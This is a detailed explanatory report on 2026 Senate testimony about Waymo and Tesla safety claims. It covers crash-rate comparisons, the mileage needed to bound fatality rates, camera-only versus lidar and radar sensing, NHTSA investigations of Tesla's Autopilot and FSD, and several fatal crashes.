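Besides the ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes he cited to Cruz, Peña reported that Waymo's cars had one-twelfth as many crashes that injured a pedestrian as human drivers would have had over the same distance, one-fifth as many with airbag deployments, and one-fifth as many with injuries of any kind. Waymo's figures at the time were based on 127 million miles of driving through September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

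The method avoids several weaknesses of Tesla's seven-fold claim. Waymo counts only miles with no human driver and compares them with human crash rates on surface streets in the areas where it operates, so easy highway miles don't improve the result. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also uses the same outcome, such as an airbag deployment, for its cars and human drivers, instead of comparing airbag crashes with tow-aways.

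Waymo researchers described the method in a peer-reviewed paper, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, that covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reported that its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. The paper covered less than half of the mileage behind the figures Peña cited, so the analysis that produced those later figures has not been peer reviewed, although its method has.

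Waymo also studied insurance claims from its first 25 million miles with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Peña cited reductions of 88 percent in property damage claims and 92 percent in bodily injury claims. Claims are a useful check because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police.

The IIHS study is the most independent test, since neither Waymo nor a business partner carried it out, although Waymo supplied the mileage data. It estimates 81 percent fewer injury crashes, or about one-fifth as many, which is very close to Peña's figure. For all police-reportable crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval is 60 to 75 percent fewer, so chance alone can't explain Waymo's advantage.

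The study also makes the limits of the evidence clearer:

- **Cities:** The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than the human one, but that result comes from just two crashes.
- **Roads:** Almost half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The researchers excluded freeways but had no mileage by speed limit, so they couldn't adjust for this.
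- **Empty cars:** Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, which lowers the number of injuries without making the driving any better.
- **Cyclists:** Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was slightly above the human rate. With only three such crashes, the result neither confirms nor refutes Waymo's claim of a large reduction in cyclist injuries.
- **Judgment:** The researchers had to decide from short and partly redacted descriptions which crashes people would have reported.

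The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that Waymo is safer than people as they actually drive, which is what matters for the number of people hurt, but Waymo could still be less safe than a sober, careful driver.

Peña's ten-fold figure is less certain than his five-fold ones because serious injuries are rare. The IIHS researchers found only two serious-injury crashes among the 64. Waymo's newer data are consistent with his figure, though. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles, and by September the figure was 95 percent, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Going from a ten-fold reduction to 95 percent halves the crash rate, but only from about 10 percent of the human rate to 5, and a few crashes could account for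 much of the change.

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results for Waymo may not apply to other companies, or even to Waymo in future cities. Waymo's record shows that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers, which supports the general case Moravy made to the committee but not his claim about Tesla's system.

### How many miles a claim needs

Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that the IIHS studied. At the average rate for human drivers in the same cities, there would have been about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of none, so even Waymo's record to the end of 2024 could not show that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers would have.

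A simple formula gives the distance that would. Suppose that a fleet has a constant rate of *r* fatal events per mile, independent of one another. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is then *e*^(−*rn*). For the 95 percent upper bound, *r* is set at the value that would make a clean record this long only 5 percent likely:

*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* miles without a death, the true rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. To bring the upper bound down to that level, a fleet needs 3 ÷ 0.000000012 miles, or 250 million, without a single death. A stronger claim needs a longer record:

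| Claim about the death rate | Miles needed with no deaths |
|---|---|
| No higher than the US average | 250 million |
| Half the US average | 500 million |
| One-seventh of the US average | 1.75 billion |
| One-tenth of the US average | 2.5 billion |

One death would raise the first requirement to about 395 million miles, even if the car was not at fault. The required mileage also rises as human driving gets safer. At the rate estimated for the first half of 2026, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need 294 million miles.

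The formula favors companies by treating all miles as equivalent. Software changes every few months, and a company can fairly count miles driven on an earlier version only if the new one is at least as safe. A clean record on quiet streets is also weak evidence of safety on freeways.

Waymo has now driven far enough to attempt the comparison, reporting 270 million miles in September (Waymo, 2026). But its headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so including them gives a more reliable result sooner.

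Tesla is much further from the 250 million miles without a death that would bring the upper bound on its death rate down to the national rate. With no deaths in 2 million driverless miles, the bound is 150 deaths per 100 million miles, or 125 times the national rate. If all 10 million miles that Tesla announced in December were driverless and free of deaths, the bound would still be 25 times the national rate. The actual rate could be far lower, but the mileage is too small to show that. At the early December pace of roughly 230,000 miles a day, the fleet would reach 250 million miles in the autumn of 2029, or sooner if it keeps growing.

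Tesla could support a claim about injuries much earlier. Human drivers in Austin have about 14 injury crashes per 10 million miles. If Tesla's cars had only three or four over that distance, the difference would probably not be due to chance. To make this comparison possible, Tesla would have to publish its driverless mileage by city, and NHTSA would have to release the crash reports for October to December.

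## Cameras without radar or lidar

Crash counts don't show whether a car detected an obstacle in time, which depends partly on its sensors. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, while Tesla's taxis drive with cameras alone. Senator Luján questioned both companies about this at the hearing, and Molla quotes the exchange.

Luján first asked Peña what redundancy does in safety-critical systems. Peña said that engineers have to "plan for the unexpected", so that if one system malfunctions, a backup can take over and the car can continue safely. Luján then asked Moravy why Tesla had limited its redundancy by removing radar. "Our human roads are designed to be operated by pure vision," Moravy replied. He also denied that Tesla lacked redundancy, saying that its cars have nine cameras, each "independently wired to our central control".

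Luján asked whether Moravy agreed with Musk that lidar and radar reduce safety. Moravy didn't say yes or no, but answered that Tesla could "solve all of the self-driving needs with vision alone". This is a more modest claim than Musk's, because cameras could be good enough even if adding other sensors would make the car safer.

Moravy's count of nine probably includes the camera that watches the driver, since Reuters counts eight on the outside of the car.

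### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and color of the light arriving from each direction. It doesn't measure distance, so software has to infer it from the images.

One clue is size. If the software knows roughly how tall an object is, it can use the formula

distance = *f* × *H* / *h*

where *H* is the object's real height, *h* is its height in the image in pixels, and *f* is a property of the lens, also in pixels. Suppose *f* is 2,000. A car 1.5 meters tall then fills 60 pixels at a distance of 50 meters and 30 pixels at 100 meters. An error of one pixel changes the estimate by about 0.8 meters at the shorter distance and by more than 3 meters at the longer one. A wrong guess about the object matters more. If the software mistakes a child 1.2 meters tall for an adult of 1.8 meters, this formula puts the child 50 percent too far away.

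Another clue to distance is how much an object shifts between two viewpoints, which can come from two cameras with overlapping views or from one camera before and after the car has moved. Near objects shift more than distant ones, so the software can estimate an object's distance without using its size. At long range, the shift becomes too small to measure well. A neural network can learn to combine these clues with others, such as where an object meets the road.

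Radar and lidar measure distance directly by timing an echo. Radar sends out radio waves, and the change in their frequency when they return also gives the object's speed toward or away from the car. Lidar sends out laser pulses. A pulse that returns after 333 billionths of a second has traveled 100 meters at the speed of light, so the object is 50 meters away. Lidar repeats this in many directions to build a three-dimensional map of its surroundings.

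| Sensor | What it measures | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and color | Glare, darkness, fog, dust, dirt on the lens |
| Radar | Distance and relative speed | Fine detail, and stationary objects among other echoes |
| Lidar | Distance and shape | Fog, heavy rain, snow, dust; it can't show the color of a traffic light |

Ordinary car radar has trouble with stationary objects, which matters for Tesla's argument. It gives only a rough direction, so the echo from a stopped car can be hard to separate from the echo of a bridge or sign behind it. Engineers can program the software to ignore echoes from stationary objects, which prevents false alarms but may also cause it to miss the stopped car. Newer high-resolution radar reduces the problem.

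Lidar provides its own light, so darkness doesn't affect it and sun glare affects it much less than it does a camera. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes several scenes where the camera image was "close to useless" and the lidar view was clean. These examples show that the difference can be large, but not how often it matters on the road.

### Nine cameras and shared failures

Moravy and Luján used "redundancy" to mean different things. Moravy meant several sensors of the same type, which protect against a fault in one of them, such as a broken cable or a cracked lens. Luján meant sensors of different types, which can also protect against conditions in which every sensor of one type fails.

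If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if a tenth of each sensor's failures come from something that affects both, such as glare or fog, they will fail together about once in 10,000 uses, which is about 100 times as often.

Reliability engineers write this as

*P* = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

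where *p* is the failure rate of one sensor and *β* is the share of failures that strike both. With *p* at one in 1,000:

| Share of failures that strike both | Both fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 uses |
| 1% | 91,000 uses |
| 10% | 9,900 uses |
| 50% | 2,000 uses |

Adding sensors of the same type barely helps once most failures are shared. If the same glare blinds every forward camera, a car with three or four of them would still be blind to the road ahead about once in 10,000 uses. Tesla's nine cameras also point in different directions, so most of them could not replace a forward camera even on a clear day. The separate wiring Moravy described provides redundancy against electrical faults but does not protect the cameras from glare.

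Sensors of different types are less likely to fail together, but they still can. Thick fog degrades both cameras and lidar, and a fault in the computer that processes all the data could disable everything at once. One type also can't fully replace another, because a car that loses its cameras can't tell a red light from a green one using lidar.

Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, as saying in August 2026 that different sensors are "not backups to each other" but complementary. Dolgov's statement and Peña's answer to Luján can both be right. Lidar and radar may let a car with a blocked camera keep track of nearby traffic while it pulls over, even if they can't support normal driving for long.

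### Tesla's removal of radar

Tesla used to combine cameras with a forward-facing radar. In May 2021 it began delivering Model 3s and Model Ys without radar in North America, and it removed radar from the Model S and Model X in 2022. Musk had told investors that radar was one of the last "crutches" he wanted to drop on the way to full autonomy, according to Claims Journal. In October 2022 Tesla also began removing its ultrasonic sensors, which use sound to detect objects close to the car. According to Electrek (2022), Tesla reasoned that people drive with eyes and a brain, so a car should use cameras and a neural network without radar data to "pollute the system".

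Drivers initially lost some features after the change. Tesla limited Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, to 75 miles per hour in cars without radar until May 2022. Fortune (2021) reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety withdrew its top safety award from those cars while it waited to test them. TechSpot's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* reports that Tesla later said its camera-only cars were better at braking automatically for pedestrians. That would be an improvement, but standard braking tests take place in clear weather, where cameras work best.

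Tesla engineers reportedly tried to talk Musk out of removing radar because rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) also quotes private messages in which Musk told the site's editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". Musk said that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. The editor replied that high-resolution radar was already available, but Musk did not respond to that point.

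Electrek's claim that Musk "privately admitted radar-plus-vision is safer" goes too far, because he said the opposite about the radar Tesla was using. But his messages undercut a general claim that cameras work best alone. If better radar would help, whether to use radar depends on what is on the market, and Tesla should revisit the decision as sensors improve.

### The case for cameras alone

Moravy is right that road builders design signs, signals and lane markings for people to see. This makes cameras essential, and Waymo uses them too. But it doesn't show that other sensors are useless.

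Dolgov accepts that human driving proves vision can be enough to drive about as well as people do, and he considers cameras reasonable for a driver-assistance product. But he argues that for a company aiming to be far safer than people, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Moravy told the committee that automation could one day bring road deaths to zero, so by his own standard matching human eyesight isn't enough.

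Tesla can fairly reply that a computer, which never gets drunk or looks away, could drive more safely than the average person even if its cameras saw no better than human eyes. How much better it could get is an open question, and Dolgov's view is a competitor's engineering judgment, not a published measurement.

Tesla's robotaxi crashes can't show that its safety has reached a ceiling, although Electrek argues that they "line up with the exact ceiling Dolgov described". A ceiling means that safety stops improving as the software gets better, and a crash rate from the first few months of a service can't reveal that trend. The crashes could also come from poor planning by software that detected the obstacle correctly.

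**Cameras are cheaper**, though this argument was stronger in 2021 than it is now. DSHR's Blog reports that lidar has become cheap enough to come as standard on most Chinese electric cars, although those units may not match the ones on a robotaxi. A company also has to pay for wiring, computing and sensor cleaning. Tesla's largest cost may come from the cars it has already sold, because it promised their owners unsupervised driving, and if that turned out to require lidar, a software update could not add it.

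Cost can matter for safety as well as profit, because a cheap system in millions of cars might prevent more deaths than a better one in a few thousand. That argument holds only if the cheap system is already safer than the drivers it replaces, which is the point in dispute.

In August 2025 Musk wrote that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", and asked which sensor the car should trust when lidar or radar conflicts with the cameras. According to Stocktwits, he was responding to Uber's chief executive, who had called for using several types of sensor.

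Engineers have a standard answer for measurements of the same thing, which is to give more weight to the more reliable one. Suppose the cameras put a car 60 meters ahead with a typical error of 6 meters, and radar puts it at 50 meters with a typical error of 1. Weighting each by one over its error squared gives

(60/36 + 50/1) / (1/36 + 1/1) ≈ 50.3 meters

The combined estimate has a typical error slightly below 1 meter, so it is better than either measurement alone. Nothing has to "win" outright.

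Musk's objection has some merit when the software misjudges which sensor to trust. If the radar echo came from a bridge and not a car, the same formula would assign high confidence to an obstacle that isn't there, and the car might brake for no reason. Removing radar eliminates that error, but also the warning radar would have given when the cameras missed a real car. A camera system can still brake for a shadow. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That decision doesn't show whether radar made such braking more or less common.

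Tesla's software also weakens the contention argument, because its network already combines camera images with sound, maps and the car's motion. Adding radar or lidar would take engineering work and new training data, but combining different inputs isn't a problem in principle.

Musk added that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways because of sensor contention. About three months later, Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in cars that still used lidar and radar.

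### NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility

The best public evidence about the limits of Tesla's cameras comes from a federal investigation of FSD (Supervised) and its earlier test version. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes, and it initially covered 2.4 million cars. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency upgraded the case on 18 March 2026, six weeks after Moravy testified, to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The case now covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related.

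NHTSA suspects a defect in the software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. The agency isn't investigating whether a car should have radar. Tesla introduced this software in 2021 as it moved to cameras alone. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes of this kind, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

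The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023 on a highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix, Arizona. Johna Story, 71, had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an accident in sun glare when a Model Y using FSD struck and killed her. Tesla settled her family's lawsuit in June 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026).

Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began working on an update to the warning software the next day. The company concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA also believes crashes may have gone unreported, because Tesla said limitations in its data kept it from identifying them consistently.

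On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests for information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far the sensors can detect and identify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It also asks why Tesla changed a warning about degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Another request concerns "direct photon counting", which Tesla told investors in April 2025 had eliminated the problem of glare. The technique uses the camera's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. It could recover detail lost in processing, but it can't restore light that fog or dust has scattered before it reaches the lens.

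NHTSA requested everything behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", writing that the document appeared relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limitations of a vision-only system. Electrek infers that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis in which radar detected things the cameras missed. That is plausible given the title and NHTSA's description, but the document isn't public, and the title doesn't show what Tesla tested or concluded.

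Tesla's answers were due by 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them, including the one about "Radar Saves Us", to 23 September. By early December, NHTSA did not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case.

Nine crashes are very few compared with the billions of miles customers have driven with FSD, and people also crash in glare and fog. Without knowing how many of those miles were in poor visibility, nobody can say whether FSD does worse than a human in the same conditions. It is also uncertain how many of the crashes radar would have prevented. Radar tracks a moving vehicle well through dust, but the older type that Tesla removed might well have missed a person standing on a highway near stopped cars.

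The investigation covers customers' cars, not Tesla's driverless taxis, but the suspected defect would be more serious in a taxi because there is no driver to brake after a late warning. Tesla can suspend its service in fog or a dust storm, but low sun is a common hazard on clear days in Texas and Florida.

### Comparing sensors under the same conditions

Researchers usually compare sensor setups by testing how well software locates and identifies cars, pedestrians and other objects in public recordings of street driving. One widely used set, nuScenes, contains camera, radar and lidar data from Boston and Singapore. Systems that combine cameras with lidar have generally done better than camera-only systems, although the gap has narrowed since 2021. That year, experts told IEEE Spectrum for its article *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that Tesla's approach faced "fundamental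 hurdles".

These results support the view that lidar adds useful information, but they are weak evidence about how well a Tesla performs. The people who labeled the scenes relied partly on lidar data, which favors systems that use lidar. Tesla trains on far more video than academic researchers have, and its software may extract more information from camera images than theirs does. An average score can hide the most important failures, because it combines errors that are usually harmless, such as misplacing a parked car by a meter, with errors that may be dangerous, such as missing a pedestrian. The tests also use recorded scenes, so they can't show whether the car would have braked in time.

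Companies have better data but also a stake in the result. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reported that Waymo had researched the question extensively and still considered lidar and radar part of the safest way to run robotaxis at scale, at least for now. Waymo's strong crash record is consistent with that view but isn't enough to isolate the sensors' contribution, because Waymo's software, maps and service areas also differ from Tesla's.

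The fairest test would use the same car, software team and roads, with and without the extra sensors. Tesla may have come closest to this, since it sold the same models with and without radar. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's validation work in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, along with any comparisons between configurations. Tesla's answers were due in September, and it can ask the agency to keep them confidential.

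## Where Tesla's driver assistance works and what it is called

Senator Markey complained that Tesla lets owners use its systems in conditions that the cars' sensors and software cannot handle. Molla quotes him asking Tesla and Waymo whether they kept their vehicles within safe, pre-mapped operational design domains. Peña said that Waymo's domain was "very well-defined" and covered road types, weather and other conditions. Moravy distinguished FSD (Supervised), which owners can use on all public roads, from the geofenced service in Austin.

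Markey replied that Teslas, unlike Waymo's cars, have nothing to stop a driver from turning on FSD or Autopilot in unsafe conditions. He called this "outrageous" and said it was partly to blame for dozens of deaths. He had raised the subject in a 2024 hearing, shown in Dailymotion's *Ed Markey Asks Expert If Tesla Drivers Are Misled*, where he gave winding roads with cross traffic as an example of conditions outside a system's domain. Farrah answered that the companies he represents were operating at Level 4.

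### Operating limits at Level 2 and Level 4

Driving systems at both levels have an operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to work. A Level 4 system must detect when the car is about to leave that domain. If fog rolls in and the company designed the system for clear weather, the car must stop safely or avoid setting out. At Level 2, the driver decides whether the road and weather are suitable and can take over if they aren't, so a carmaker can put the limit in the owner's manual and leave the driver to respect it.

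Moravy's distinction is correct on the SAE scale, and Markey's comparison with Waymo was somewhat unfair because it matched a supervised product against a driverless one. But Markey's concern doesn't depend on that comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes a dangerous error every 20,000 miles on a divided highway and every 1,000 miles on a country road with junctions. If drivers miss 2 percent of the errors, the car crashes every million miles on the highway and every 50,000 on the country road. For the country road to be as safe as the highway, drivers there could miss only one error in 1,000.

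A company can keep the system off harder roads or try to make drivers more watchful. Some carmakers do both. General Motors and Ford, for example, limit their hands-free systems to roads they have mapped.

NHTSA found evidence for part of Markey's charge in an Autopilot investigation that it closed in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) lists 145 crashes in which a Tesla lost traction on wet or otherwise slippery roads, conditions in which Tesla recommended against using the system. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway. The first death NHTSA investigated, in Florida in 2016, also involved a truck crossing the road.

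Markey's phrase "any road under any conditions" is a slight overstatement. The software sometimes won't engage or hands back control, for instance when it detects a blinded camera, although NHTSA is investigating whether it does so reliably in poor visibility. Outsiders also can't check how often crashes happen beyond a system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. Companies must report whether the car was within that domain, but Tesla has NHTSA withhold its answers, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026).

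### The names and the attention checks

Tesla holds that the driver must supervise and is to blame for failing to do so. NHTSA accepts the first claim, writing in its file on FSD's traffic violations that the driver of a Level 2 car "remains fully responsible at all times for driving the vehicle". Tesla also put the word "Supervised" in the product's name, so buyers have at least some notice of the requirement.

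Critics answer that people predictably stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, and that a company should design for the drivers it will actually have. AgriNews (2023) cites studies in which people came to trust automation too much and began to "zone out". Smith made a related point to Luján at the hearing, saying that safe design includes knowing that the human is able to drive when the system calls for it.

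Markey told Moravy that the name Full Self-Driving was "very misleading", because the driver still has to supervise. NHTSA had already criticized the older product's name on similar grounds in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), writing that "Autopilot" suggests "drivers not being in control", whereas other carmakers prefer words such as "assist" or "team". The agency didn't measure how much the name changed drivers' behavior. The design may matter more than the name. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which gives drivers a reason not to intervene. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and resumed afterwards.

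NHTSA's main concern was how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. For years the cars checked mainly for hands on the steering wheel, which some drivers found easy to fool. NHTSA identified 109 crashes where the front of a Tesla hit something in its path and the agency could determine when the hazard became visible. An attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see the hazard in 59 of these crashes, including 19 with at least ten seconds. Yet in 82 percent of the crashes with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, despite having satisfied Tesla's checks. The agency concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" in combining a capable system with weak supervision of drivers.

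At the hearing, Luján said he had evidence that Tesla salespeople were teaching buyers to defeat the hands-on-wheel check with steering-wheel weights. *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* lists a request that someone "commit to sending an order out" to stop a practice, which was probably addressed to Moravy on this subject. Luján's evidence doesn't appear to be public, so this remains an allegation. If it is true, Tesla would have trouble blaming customers for misuse that its own staff taught them.

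The dispute over Tesla's marketing has had legal consequences, including a $243 million verdict against the company in Florida. Cantwell told the committee that Tesla had changed its marketing only because California would otherwise have stopped it from selling cars there. This is broadly right, but California had threatened only a 30-day suspension. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly, and threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars. In February 2026, about two weeks after the hearing, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state and would keep its license. Tesla still sells Full Self-Driving, now labeled "(Supervised)."

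### The Autopilot recall and its adequacy

Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. In its filing, the company said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. It also accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

The remedy was a software update that, according to Teslarati, made visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to turn on and off. It also added checks for drivers who used Autosteer away from highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs, and it suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8 percent of the cars had received the update by January 2026. That completion rate is excellent, but it does not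 measure whether drivers became more attentive.

NHTSA doubted that they had. It opened an inquiry into the recall on the day it closed the original case. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons:

- At least 20 cars with the update had crashed in the ways the recall was meant to prevent.
- Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.
- Tesla had sent out other updates that seemed to address the same problems, without making them part of the recall.

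The agency also tested the update. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, with the car's camera obscured, the agency could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the fix. This suggests the update did little for a driver the camera couldn't see, but it doesn't rule out an improvement when the camera had a clear view.

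The 20 crashes alone are not enough to show that the recall failed. They happened over about four and a half months, or fewer than five a month, compared with about 17 a month that NHTSA counted in the same three categories in the year to August 2023. The drop may not be real, because reports of some later crashes had probably not reached the agency yet, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles people drove with Autopilot in either period.

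NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion in the more than two and a half years since.

### The 13 fatal crashes and the 65 deaths

Cantwell told the committee that a 2024 NHTSA report had linked Autopilot to hundreds of crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. She quoted the number accurately. NHTSA's own description is narrower, because it wrote that "foreseeable driver misuse" had played an apparent role in the 13, which killed 14 people. The agency started with 956 crashes, dating from January 2018 to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use:

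| NHTSA's finding | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost traction | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently turned off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| An early version of FSD was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully in use | 81 | 7 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
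| Other | 37 | 0 |
| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

The "hundreds" are the 467 crashes in the first three rows. NHTSA set aside the other 489, including the FSD crashes, so the 13 fatal crashes are evidence about Autopilot and provide almost no evidence about the product covered by Moravy's crash figures. "At least" is fair because some of the crashes with too little information may belong with the 13, and because Tesla had not received automatic reports of every Autopilot crash.

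Cantwell attributed her second figure, 65 deaths linked to Tesla's automated technologies, to safety advocates. It matches the November 2025 count in *Every Tesla Accident Resulting in Death*, a list on the volunteer website Tesla Deaths. That count includes two deaths with FSD. It covers crashes where use of the system was claimed as well as those where it was confirmed, regardless of who was at fault. Testimony submitted to the Oregon Legislature gives the same total, of which NHTSA investigations or expert testimony had verified 54. Based on that count, Markey's "dozens of deaths" is reasonable as a count of deaths in crashes where the system was in use, but not of deaths the system caused.

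A separate site, Tesla Death, listed 104 Autopilot deaths and six FSD deaths by late October 2026. Its Autopilot count is 39 higher than the other site's count from a year earlier, but their totals for all deaths involving Teslas differ by only 23, so part of the gap probably comes from the sites classifying the same crashes differently.

### Jeffrey Nissen's death

Cantwell cited a crash in her state, Washington, involving Jeffrey Nissen, a 28-year-old motorcyclist from Stanwood. She said that Autopilot had failed to recognize his stopped motorcycle, but the system in use was Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. According to the Washington State Patrol's *Case Summary*, a Model S was following Nissen in stop-and-go traffic on State Route 522 on 19 April 2024 with FSD turned on. The car ran over the motorcycle and pinned him underneath.

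Her mistake is understandable, because HeraldNet's *Stanwood family sues Tesla over deadly Autopilot crash* cites a trooper's statement, made at the time of the crash, that mentioned Autopilot. In July 2024 the state patrol announced that the car had been using FSD, as Krisher reported for the Associated Press in *Tesla driver in 522 crash that killed motorcyclist in spring*. The correction makes the case more relevant to Moravy's testimony, because he offered FSD (Supervised) as proof of how safe automation could be.

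The driver admitted that he had been looking at his phone, and police arrested him. He told the emergency dispatcher that he wasn't sure how the crash had happened, according to MPR News (2025). Nissen's family is suing Tesla, alleging that the car was defective. The driver's admission and the family's claim can both be true. Someone watching the road would very likely have seen a motorcycle directly ahead in slow traffic, and a system that follows other vehicles should have detected it too. It would take the car's data to establish whether the software failed to detect the motorcycle, as Cantwell said, or detected it and responded badly.

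### What "engaged" proves

Because of the 30-second window in the Standing General Order, a company may have to report driver assistance as engaged even if it switched off half a mile before a crash at highway speed. The crash report entry doesn't show whether the system was still on at impact, what it was doing, or whether it caused the crash. Tesla also has the software version withheld, so the public often can't tell whether a crash involved Autopilot or FSD.

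Between August 2022 and August 2023, NHTSA reviewed 14 fatal Tesla crashes reported under the order, which gives an idea of how often a reported crash implicates the system. It placed four in the pattern of inattentive drivers hitting something ahead, and another involved FSD. In eight others, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully in use, or the crash was unrelated to Autopilot. The remaining crash was indeterminate.

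In June 2026, a Model 3 drove into a family's house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Tesla Death's entry describes the driver as "on autopilot", but in July the National Transportation Safety Board found that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, identifies the system as FSD and notes that NHTSA was also investigating. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, as Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* reports.

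The design can still be at fault when a driver overrides the system, though. In the 111 crashes where drivers seem to have turned off the steering by accident, the cruise control stayed on and the car drifted out of its lane. NHTSA counted those crashes as part of the problem with Autopilot. Flooring the accelerator is a much clearer case of a driver override, although the finding doesn't include the driver's reason for doing it.

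### Fatal crashes reported in 2026

Most of the other fatal crashes reported in 2026 have not had that kind of investigation. Electrek has been matching Tesla's redacted reports to local news stories using the few unredacted details, such as the city, the time and the car's speed. Lambert reports that Tesla withholds the crash description in 99.9 percent of its driver-assistance reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs.

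Two of the matches are in New Jersey. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista and killed Stephen Field, 82. In August a Model Y crossed the median of Route 55 and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member from Pennsylvania. Tesla reported driver assistance as engaged in both crashes. The headline *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) is accurate as long as "engaged" has its 30-second meaning. Another vehicle is unlikely to be at fault when a car misses a stop sign or crosses a median, so these crashes look worse for Tesla than an average report. But the driver may have overridden the system in either crash, as in Texas.

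Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had the reasons for the stops redacted. A Tesla may stop because of a false alarm or, by design, because its driver no longer responds to warnings. Without the descriptions, readers cannot tell a software failure from a safety feature working as intended. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further fatal crashes with driver assistance engaged.

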